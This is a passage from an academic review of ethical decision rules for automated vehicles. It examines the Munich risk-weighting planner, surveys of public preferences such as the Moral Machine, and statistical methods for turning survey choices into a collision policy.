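A more serious problem appears with two people, such as a passenger and a pedestrian. If one faces a risk of 0.4 and the other none, the total-risk and equality terms, weighted equally, add up to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the safer person's risk also rises to 0.4, the sum falls to 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. Provided the worst possible harm is unchanged, the planner scores the second situation as better, although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In a two-person scene, it happens whenever the equality weight is more than half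 the total-risk weight.

Responsibility makes levelling down easier. Geisslinger and colleagues kept *r* below 1 so that the planner would never raise a responsible person's risk without benefit. This limit is enough for the total-risk term alone, but the equality term can override it. With the weights in Geisslinger's dissertation (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm), levelling down occurs in a two-person scene if the safer person is more than about 55% responsible.

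Apart from the responsibility term, the blend depends only on outcomes and their probabilities, so it is best described as a pluralist form of consequentialism. Some pluralists would accept that description, but they would still have to justify the weights, and few would want that justification to depend on onlookers. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner on related grounds in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to later researchers' summary, Kirchmair and Paulo found it unclear how the designers selected the principles and how the planner resolves conflicts between them.

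### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. The researchers compared their "ethical" planner, with equal weights, to a "selfish" one that minimises only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignores risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car. As a result, they did not test the part of the planner closest to deontological ideas about fault.

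Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison using the survey-derived weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, and also tests each principle alone. The table gives the total harm in the simulated crashes. The harm score is a probability of serious injury, so each total can be read roughly as an expected number of serious injuries.

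| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Of whom vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical blend | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner cuts harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50, and raises harm to its own car by 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car. Harm also appears to shift to people in other vehicles, for whom the table shows a rise from 3.16 to 4.23, about twice the increase for the planner's own car. Those people did not choose to ride in an automated vehicle, so anyone who justifies the shift by the passengers'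 consent would need a different argument for them.

Total harm falls by only 0.33, or about a third of one serious injury over 2,000 scenarios. A few crashes could reverse a difference that small. Both planners differ much more from the standard one, which is good evidence that considering risk at all helps everyone in these scenarios.

Most of the benefit to vulnerable road users comes from counting other people's risk rather than from blending principles. Minimising total risk alone brings their harm down to 1.58. Adding the equality and worst-harm principles lowers it by another 0.08 but raises the total by 0.31. The equality principle on its own protects vulnerable road users best, but it comes close to levelling down because, compared with minimising total risk, it adds 5.42 to the harm in the planner's own car and reduces harm to everyone else by only 0.08.

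The worst-harm principle is meant to give priority to the worst-off, yet vulnerable road users suffer more harm under it than under the selfish planner. This is probably because the principle ignores how likely each harm is, so a planner following it will accept a likely crash to avoid a very unlikely one that would be slightly worse.

The maximum acceptable risk affected total harm more than the choice among the blend, total risk alone and selfishness did. Adding a limit of 10⁻⁵ to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 and barely changed how the harm was distributed. A stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that the simulator's fixed traffic caused this increase, since a car that slows down or stops may be hit by vehicles that would have braked in reality.

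Other simplifications limit what can be concluded from the figures. The scenarios are much harder than normal traffic, and the winning entries in a 2023 competition using CommonRoad solved only 36% to 50% of them. The planner accounts for uncertainty about where others will go, but not for errors in detecting or locating them. Its predictions also assign some probability to places where a vehicle cannot drive, so it underestimates the probability of collisions on the road. It has no information about how many people are in another vehicle or where they are sitting. The same harm model apparently guides the planner and scores the crashes, so an error in the model would not show up in the results.

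A simulation can show the consequences of the weights but cannot justify them. Geisslinger and his co-authors say that society should set the weights by consensus, and they present their own equal weights only as an example. The planner was also still unproven on the road. TUM (2023), the university where they developed it, announced plans to test it in a research vehicle called EDGAR, but the dissertation reports only simulations.

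### Scoring trajectories against people's reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score trajectories by what particular people have reason to want. Another planner produces the trajectories, so the method could also be applied to a learned policy. In their simulation, a car is behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal, with no oncoming traffic. A policymaker cares about lane rules, the driver about delay, and the cyclist about clearance and not being followed for long. The method gives each person a score from 0 to 1 at every moment, averages each person's scores over the trajectory, and then takes a weighted sum across the three people.

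With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. This is partly because the formulas penalize a close pass only lightly. Passing one metre closer than the cyclist's preferred distance lowers the clearance part of their score by only about 18%, and only while the car is that close. Averaging over the whole trajectory reduces the penalty further. The Munich planner uses the highest risk at any moment instead of an average, so a brief close pass would count in full.

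Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which trajectory ranked first. Suryana and colleagues associate giving the policymaker the dominant weight with deontology, and emphasizing safety and comfort with consequentialism. But the method adds up scores in both cases, so enough convenience can always outweigh the law.

They also multiply the total by a *balance factor*, which falls as the weights become less equal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero. It is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. However, the factor depends only on the weights, so it scales every trajectory's score by the same amount and cannot change which trajectory ranks first, unless it reduces all the scores to zero. Giving a cyclist a very small weight would lower the overall score in the designers' report, but the factor would not make the car leave the cyclist more room.

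## What surveys and driving-simulator studies say people prefer

The designers of the Munich planner left its weights for society to set. Since about 2015, psychologists have used online questionnaires and driving simulators to find out what people would want a car to do in an emergency. Most of these studies use cases like Foot's tram, in which somebody is certain to die and the respondent only decides who.

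### A good car for other people

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved until it was about as high as in the first survey.

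The respondents were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in one with someone else, in some cases a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on balance, but they put their likelihood of buying a car that minimises casualties at a median of 19 out of 100, against 50 for one that always protects its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that kills its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

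Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a *social dilemma*. Everyone might be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each person would rather ride in one that doesn't. Governments often regulate to solve such problems, but these respondents disliked the idea. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. The researchers concluded that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented by slowing the adoption of a safer technology.

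This conclusion depends on what people said in 2015 about buying a product that did not exist, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that these attitudes may not last. It also assumes that people will buy the cars rather than ride in driverless taxis, where passengers do not choose the collision policy and may never think about it.

People who approve of a collision policy but would not buy a car that follows it are not contradicting themselves, since people often decline to do what they consider best. But a designer who wants to follow "public preferences" has to choose between people's moral judgements and what they plan to buy.

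### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a public website to collect 39.61 million decisions on dilemmas from 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a car whose brakes had failed and two groups, one of which would die. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually in sessions of 13 scenarios.

The scenarios varied nine factors, six of which described the members of the groups: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also randomised whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

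For each factor, the researchers calculated an *average marginal component effect*. This is the probability that users spare a group with some feature, minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. The effect for age was 0.49. Because each age scenario set younger people against older ones, users spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, a split of roughly 53% to 47%. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers.

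Copying these effects into a cost function as weights would be a mistake, because their sizes depend on how the researchers built the scenarios. Gender scenarios, for example, always set men against women. Awad and colleagues added some scenarios with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the main results. They expect that giving such scenarios equal space would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase those of staying on course, being a pedestrian and crossing legally.

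Preferences also differed between countries. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, a statistical grouping produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern users also cared less about sparing humans over pets. Users from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the greater number. Users from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who cross illegally, so a policy that gives jaywalkers less protection would probably be less popular there.

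These users found the website themselves instead of being sampled, and Awad and his co-authors tell policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what a society wants. They defend the data by noting that the differences between countries match known cultural ones. The further a country's culture is from that of the United States, the more its users' choices tend to differ from American ones (a rank correlation of 0.49). This supports the comparisons between countries more than the national averages. If the website attracted people interested in technology in every country, the clusters of countries could still be right even if every national average was wrong.

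### Omission bias

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Calling this a bias assumes that the difference between acting and not acting has no moral importance. A utilitarian would accept that assumption, but Foot would say that people who draw the distinction are often right.

The Moral Machine included the choice between staying and swerving to measure omission bias, and the effect was weak (0.06). One possible reason is that respondents, like Woollard, don't think a car that stays in its lane and runs someone over is merely allowing harm. In Bonnefon and colleagues' fourth survey, people gave many points to an algorithm that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten, but few to one that swerves into one pedestrian to save one. Omission bias could explain the low score, but so could the fact that swerving in that case doesn't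 reduce the number of deaths.

People object to action much more strongly when it uses somebody as a means. In a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, about 90% of people considered it permissible to divert a trolley from a larger group towards one person, but only about 10% accepted pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Both options involve acting, so omission bias cannot explain the difference, though the doctrine of double effect can. The wording of the cases may also contribute. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, review experiments in which people chose to save the greater number more often, and faster, when the researchers spelled out all the consequences. A swerving car usually resembles the diverted trolley, since its plan seldom depends on hitting anyone, so the weak resistance to diverting the trolley is more relevant to a collision policy than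 the strong resistance to pushing.

### Choosing at the wheel

People answering questionnaires have time to think and feel no danger. Several German researchers have instead put people in virtual-reality cars. In 2017, Leon Sütfeld and colleagues used this method to test whether a model that assigns a value to each possible victim could describe drivers' choices, and to study how time pressure affected those choices.

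Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, tested 216 people and analysed the choices of 189, whose average age was 24. Participants travelled at a constant speed on a two-lane road. When obstacles appeared in both lanes, participants had four seconds to decide whether to change lane, and the screen went black just before the collision. They were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. They also considered the ages of possible victims, and would swerve onto a pavement if that saved more lives.

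Faulhaber and colleagues ran a similar study. According to Mayer, Bell and Buchner's summary, it found that people became more willing to sacrifice themselves as the number they could save increased. The title of the 2017 preprint states its conclusion: *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*.

People who sacrifice themselves in a simulator don't get hurt, so these results probably overstate how often people would do it on a real road. Bergmann and colleagues reduced the incentive to look heroic by telling participants, truthfully, that nobody could see their decisions. Participants could steer but not brake, so the design also left out the most obvious response to an emergency.

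### Offering a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that some of the Moral Machine's results arose because users had to favour one group or the other. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population. About half had to say which of two groups a car should save. The others could also answer that it should treat both equally.

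Among respondents who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. These figures are compatible because even someone with almost no preference has to pick a group in a forced choice, so the result shows which group people favor but not how strongly.

In their published reply, Awad's team objected that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not, although one could equally describe equal treatment as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried to deal with this in a second survey, of 843 people, where they reworded the third answer to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now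 wanted it to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. Awad's team calculated that support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad's team also released answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Users most often chose the midpoint for gender, fitness, status, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers, but they still favoured larger groups, younger people and those crossing legally. Each slider started at a position based on the user's own earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. This makes the slider results weaker evidence on age, where the two teams disagree most. The preference for saving more people appears with every method, but respondents no longer favour high-status people when they can choose equal treatment.

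### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Answers also depend on the role respondents imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned 325 people to the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. A car could either hit an obstacle and kill its passenger, or hit one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Whatever the number of pedestrians, people in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people in the passenger role were the least.

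Still, most participants in every role would sacrifice the passenger if that saved enough people. In a further experiment, Mayer and her co-authors asked indirectly to check whether people were just trying to look good, and found no sign of it. Most of the 325 participants were young and about three quarters were women, so the exact proportions may not hold for drivers in general.

In a 2023 survey of 460 people by Sui, respondents chose to save the greater number when only pedestrians were at risk, but were reluctant to sacrifice themselves even to save five others. Findings differ on whether people would sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian. Mayer and colleagues describe earlier work by Frank and others in which most people in the passenger role would do so, but only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of that choice.

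Martin and colleagues report that people's moral judgements and their choices no longer diverge once they can consider a situation from every position in it. If that is right, the conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy comes largely from picturing themselves in the passenger seat. A policy covers people in all of these positions, so answers given from every position seem a better guide to it than a buyer's answers. However, relying on such answers comes close to assuming impartiality, and people who think a manufacturer owes its passengers special protection would not accept that assumption.

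### Asking the same person twice

Researchers normally ask each survey question once and treat the answer as the person's view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with a life-and-death choice about kidney allocation rather than a collision. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and saw six pairs of patients repeatedly in a different layout.

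The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. Participants repeated their usual answer about 99% of the time for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time for the three controversial pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. The unusual answers took longer, so haste doesn't seem to explain them. People changed their answers more often when their own priorities made the two patients nearly equal.

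Moral judgments are similarly unstable in dilemmas that are closer to a collision. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) presented participants three times, six to eight days apart, with the same dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their judgement.

Changes like these matter less for a whole population than for an individual. Suppose 70% of people favour swerving in some case, and everyone gives the opposite of their real view 14% of the time. A survey would then find 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14, or about 64%, in favour, which is still a majority but understates the real support. A car that learned its owner's ethics from one session could learn the opposite of the owner's real view. Boerstler and colleagues fitted separate models to different sessions by the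 same person, and on average these agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%, so part of the disagreement comes from the fitting.

### What the people who build the cars say

Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts in the design, deployment and regulation of automated vehicles, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing them. The interviewers described two cases. In one, a car must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder drops into a car's path. Staying on course would kill the car's only occupant, while mounting the pavement would kill a pedestrian there. The interviewers then changed the details to see what would change each expert's mind.

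Seventeen experts cited saving more lives, ten cited the rules of the road, and ten cited responsibility for the danger. Five would consider how good or valuable the people were, and three would protect the car's occupant whatever else changed. Eight of the ten who cited responsibility kept their first answer about the boulder however many lives were at stake. One explained that the occupant had chosen the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not, which resembles Kauppinen's argument about consent.

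Some of the support for saving more lives had a practical basis, although it would have been counted as utilitarian in a questionnaire. Two experts said that steering towards one person is safer than steering towards a group because a group's movements are harder to predict.

The experts' views were about as unsettled as the public's. Thirteen experts kept their view in both cases, eight changed it in both, and eleven moved towards a new view without committing to it. These counts don't reliably show how common each opinion is among engineers, because the experts came mainly from Western countries and each received different follow-up questions.

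### One theory, several or none?

No single theory fits all these answers. The table compares the main findings with two of the rules from earlier sections.

| What people tend to say | Minimise total harm | Never steer danger onto anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice one person to save ten | Fits | Conflicts |
| Do not sacrifice the passenger to save one pedestrian | Either choice is allowed | Fits |
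| Divert the trolley, but do not push the man | Conflicts on pushing | Conflicts on diverting |
| Favour people who cross legally | Fits only if it improves behaviour | Not covered |
| Ignore gender and status | Fits | Fits |
| Buy the car that always protects its passengers | Conflicts | Conflicts |

The closest single description is probably a moderate deontology, which minimises harm but attaches a finite penalty to sacrificing someone. Adding self-interest would account for the last row. Bonnefon's and Mayer's studies both support this reading, because willingness to sacrifice the passenger grew with the number of pedestrians, as it would if people had different thresholds. If everyone were either a strict utilitarian, who would approve of the sacrifice as soon as it saved two people, or an absolutist, who never would, approval would jump between one and two people saved and then stay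 flat.

However, unreliable answers could produce a similar slope. Boerstler and colleagues found that people waver most over close decisions, so a utilitarian might answer less consistently when the choice is two against one than when it is ten against one. Group percentages cannot separate these explanations. For example, the Moral Machine's 53% for staying on course could come from millions of people who hardly care, or from two large, nearly equal groups with strong opposing preferences.

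The answers also don't settle the running example. The preference for saving more people counts against braking in lane (A), which endangers two pedestrians. But those pedestrians crossed against the light, so the preference for sparing people who obey the law counts in favour of A. Choosing an action requires weighing the two preferences against each other, which researchers have tried to do by fitting models to Moral Machine data. Respondents also judged cases in which people were certain to die, whereas the pedestrians and the cyclist each face a 0.5 chance of a collision that might not kill them.

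### Should preferences guide the policy at all?

Even a clear majority view could be wrong. Keeling (2017) raised this problem in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a reply to Sütfeld and colleagues. As he reconstructs their argument, people's moral intuitions vary with context, so no moral truth holds in every context, and cars should therefore copy what people do in each one. Keeling replies that general moral principles could exist even if people's intuitions vary, and that nobody can infer how cars should behave from people's behavior alone.

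Someone could fill that gap by claiming that human snap judgements determine what is right in a collision. Keeling finds this hard to believe, because people reason badly under pressure and engineers can take their time. He would start from one of the best available moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, even for a car that later refined its policy by learning.

Keeling's objection to snap judgements is convincing, but it doesn't apply to opinions people form after time to think. The two may not differ much anyway, since Bergmann and colleagues mention further data in which drivers' choices in the simulator correlated strongly with what observers rated as acceptable. Keeling's alternative also raises the question of which moral theory is best again, and engineers who cannot answer it might reasonably want to know what the public thinks.

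Bergmann and his co-authors agree that an "ought" does not follow from an "is". They defend surveys by appealing to Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. A widely shared judgement then counts against a principle that contradicts it, but people may give up the judgement on reflection.

Awad and colleagues make a more modest claim for the Moral Machine, which is that policymakers should know where the public is likely to object, even if they decide to overrule the public. For instance, a government that gives children no priority should expect a backlash when a car kills one, and should be ready to explain its decision. This defence uses preferences as evidence of what people will accept, so it doesn't have to assume that the majority is right.

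Bigman and Gray argue that forced choices can reveal biases that people would not want cars to act on. If the Moral Machine website had made users choose between black and white people, the totals might have revealed racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They think the same reasoning applies to gender, age and class. Bonnefon, who worked on the Moral Machine, has said that the team included social status to highlight the limits of using such experiments for policy.

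Critics also call the scenarios unrealistic. Azim Shariff, another member of the team, replied in Inside Science that a car's exact position on the road will rarely seem to raise a moral problem, but over millions or billions of situations it will determine whether more cyclists or more passengers die. He calls this the "statistical trolley problem". His argument is a good reason to take the trade-off seriously, but it gives less support to the survey results because, as Nyholm and Smids observed, people may judge small risks differently from certain deaths.

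Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025; reviewed by Hölzer 2025 in *Enter Technico*) offers the most detailed proposal for using public preferences. Paulo and Kirchmair adopt a method that Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane call *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*. Researchers first screen out survey answers that reflect bias or poor survey design. A policy then gains support by matching the remaining preferences and by agreeing with established moral theories. Where the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker. On age, for example, the surveys conflict, Kantians reject any distinction, and utilitarians may favour the young because they have longer to live. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore apply the right to equality and conclude that the car should ignore age.

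Hölzer likes the approach but finds it underspecified, because Paulo and Kirchmair do not explain how to balance preferences against theories and because several policies could pass every test without violating anyone's rights. He also thinks that appealing to human rights may only repeat a conclusion already reached through moral theory. He objects on technical grounds that cars cannot reliably detect age, gender or status, or always count the people in front of them, so surveys should ask about things a car can detect.

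Hölzer also challenges the book's main empirical claim, that most people want cars to save the larger group even when they can choose equal treatment. Paulo and Kirchmair cite Bigman and Gray as finding that 81.6% favoured saving more lives and 17.9% favoured equality. Hölzer thinks the two figures are reversed, based on the supplement to Bigman and Gray's second survey. The published exchange makes this unlikely. Awad's team noted that equality was the most common answer to every question in the first survey except whether to save many rather than few. Bigman and Gray reported that the second survey's results differed substantially from the first's only on legal behaviour.

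Hölzer, who works on automated driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity, concludes that cars should brake by default and not swerve, because a swerve takes the car where it can predict less and may endanger people who have done nothing wrong. Bergmann and colleagues had warned that some people propose braking and staying in lane to avoid the moral question, when it is itself a moral position. Hölzer defends it as a moral position and claims support from survey findings about people who obey the law. The preference for saving more people supports his conclusion less, since it favours swerving whenever the car can tell that this would hurt fewer people. His case therefore depends on how often a car can tell, and neither Bonnefon's surveys nor the Moral Machine included questions about what it should do when it cannot.

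## Turning survey answers into a decision rule

A planner needs a number for each manoeuvre, but a survey like the Moral Machine records only which of two outcomes each respondent chose. The usual way to convert choices into numbers is to assume that people give each outcome a score, that random noise shifts the scores when they choose, and that they pick the outcome with the higher resulting score. When two scores are close, the same person will sometimes pick one outcome and sometimes the other.

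If V(*x*) is the score of outcome *x*, the *Thurstone-Mosteller model* gives the probability of choosing *x* over *y* as

P = Φ(V(*x*) − V(*y*))

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. The *Bradley-Terry model* uses a slightly different curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(*x*) − V(*y*))))

When the scores are equal, both models give *x* a 50% chance of being chosen. When *x* is ahead by 1, Thurstone-Mosteller gives 84% and Bradley-Terry 73%. Fitting either model means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Nobody can score every possible accident separately, so researchers usually describe each outcome by its features, such as the number of children saved, and make its score V a weighted sum of them. They then only need to fit the weights.

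### One rule from 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a complete decision rule this way, in four steps:

1. **Collect.** They took 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people from the Moral Machine website.
2. **Learn.** They fitted a separate Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person, with 23 weights.
3. **Summarise.** They averaged everybody's weights into one set, because a car has no time to consult a million models in an emergency.
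4. **Aggregate.** The car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and applies a voting rule to the rankings that the summary model implies.

They meant the last step only for emergencies in which every technical way out has failed and no legal constraint settles the matter.

Different voting rules can select different options from the same rankings. Suppose 45% of people rank the manoeuvres in the running example A, C, B, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, B, A. Counting first choices selects braking in lane (A), while the Borda rule selects the barrier (C). Noothigattu and his co-authors prove that their system never has to choose between such rules. A voting rule is *neutral* if it treats all options alike, and *monotonic* if moving up in people's rankings can never make an option lose. Under any rule that has both properties and treats all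 voters alike, the option with the highest modelled score wins or ties for first. Step 4 therefore only requires computing one weighted sum per option and taking the largest.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because it applies to the summary model, not to the people. The model gives each option one score plus noise, so its imaginary voters differ only by chance. No such model can reproduce the electorate above, whose three groups disagree systematically. The voting rules give the same result in step 4 because step 3 averaged away the disagreement that would have made their results differ.

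A clear advantage of using a single score is that adding a manoeuvre nobody would choose, like the bus queue in the earlier example, can't change which of the other options wins, because each option's score depends only on its own features. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a version of this property, which they call stability, for the Borda rule and one other voting rule.

They report that the fitted system chose the same option as the Borda rule applied to the individual models from step 2 in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging the models therefore changes few decisions, but these figures are not evidence that the individual models accurately describe the people they were fitted to.

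Moral Machine users gave about 14 answers each, which may be too few to fit models with 23 weights. In a test on simulated voters with known preferences over ten features, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. With only 14 answers, many different sets of weights will usually match all of a person's choices. Doubling the weights in a matching set makes those choices more probable under the model, so the fitting process keeps increasing the weights until something in the software stops it. The size of the weights then affects the result, because a person with larger weights shifts the average more. Consistent respondents gained influence in much the same way in Martinho's study of Dutch commuters.

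More answers from each person would help the models predict choices more accurately. Noothigattu and his colleagues mention a related project for a Pittsburgh food charity, where many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and the fitted models predicted about 90% of their choices.

### Borrowing answers from other people

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a way to estimate a person's weights from a short questionnaire. They assume that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the norm of a group, such as a country, and estimate the individual weights and the group norm together. Someone who has answered few questions gets weights close to the norm, and further answers move the weights towards that person's own views. The model also estimates which weights are correlated. If people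 who strongly protect infants also tend to protect pregnant women, an answer about one is evidence about the other.

To test this, they fitted the model to eight answers from each person and predicted the next five. Its accuracy kept improving as the sample grew from 4 people to 128. A version that modeled each person separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use other people's answers. People also took longer over dilemmas that the model rated as close, which suggests that its scores partly reflect how hard the choices were.

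The method predicts well, but it could hide the people who matter most to the question of competing theories. If someone always refuses to let the car swerve, but lives in a country where most people prefer to save more lives, eight answers may not be enough to pull that person's weights far from the norm. The model would then represent them as having a weak preference for saving more lives. And if a country consists of two opposed camps, a bell curve puts its norm between them, at a view nobody holds. Kim and colleagues leave open how to turn the weights into a policy, and suggest the voting system as a natural complement.

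### Which theory can a score express?

A weighted sum of outcome features is consequentialist in form. Two manoeuvres that harm the same people get the same score, however the harm comes about, unless a feature records that difference, so it's worth checking which features the sum includes.

In Noothigattu's system, 20 of the 23 features count characters of different types, such as girls, male athletes and dogs. The other three are the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. No feature indicates whether the car stayed in its lane or swerved, although the website varied this. Even if all 1.3 million people had refused ever to swerve, their answers would have looked like noise, and the fitted rule could not have reflected that preference.

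The legality feature does add a consideration that is not purely about outcomes. The rule can give less protection to the pedestrians in the running example because they crossed against the light, much as the Munich planner's responsibility term does. But the rule cannot represent an objection to the swerve itself.

Kim and his co-authors predict whether a person will swerve by comparing the values of the two outcomes, and they don't discuss a weight for swerving itself. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), a philosophical critique, observes that Kim's team assume respondents make utilitarian decisions. It also notes that Noothigattu's team call their system's decisions "credible" but never say that this means ethical.

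Adding the missing feature is easy, and Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) did so in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They fitted several models to 15,226,477 Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians, and tested each model on choices not used to fit it.

| Model | What it uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| "Deontological" | Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
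| "Utilitarian" | A value for each type of character, added up | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | Both of the above | 75.6% |
| Extended hybrid | The hybrid plus further principles and their combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | The same facts, in no fixed form | 76.8% |
| Ceiling | The majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The labels are loose, since the "utilitarian" model can give an executive more weight than a homeless person and the "deontological" one leaves out the number of deaths. But the hybrid counts lives and attaches a finite penalty to swerving, so it is a form of the moderate deontology that seemed to fit the survey answers best. Its better predictions only weakly support that reading. The model uses one set of weights for everybody, so a mixture of strict utilitarians and people who never swerve could also make it predict better than the other two.

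In some dilemmas, the car is heading for a human who is crossing illegally and can swerve into an animal that is crossing legally. The hybrid often predicted that people would let the human die, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between human and animal. However, most people saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues improved the model by adding a separate principle that puts humans before animals, which suggests that people settle some comparisons by priority instead of by adding up values and penalties.

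The model then needed an exception for criminals. In a follow-up experiment, participants saved a criminal over a dog between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other people over a dog. The exception makes the model more accurate at predicting people's choices, but a car that used it would behave worse by almost any moral theory. A team that chose among fitted models by predictive accuracy alone would build the participants' attitude toward criminals into its policy.

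### What averaging does to a minority

Even if the features are right and everyone's weights are known exactly, the policy depends on how the weights are combined. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that averaging them treats minorities worse than one might expect.

They picture each person's weights as an arrow of length 1. There are two groups, everyone within a group agrees, and the cases are spread evenly in every direction. Two arrows then disagree on a share of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. The average arrow lies somewhere between the two, and the minority wins this share of the disputed cases:

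(angle from the majority's arrow to the average) / (angle between the two groups)

A policy might have two features, the harm a manoeuvre prevents and whether it avoids steering danger onto anyone. If a utilitarian 60% of people care only about the first and a deontological 40% only about the second, their arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles. The average across everyone is (0.6, 0.4), which is 33.7° from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 33.7/90, or 37%, of the disputed cases, slightly less than its 40% share of the population.

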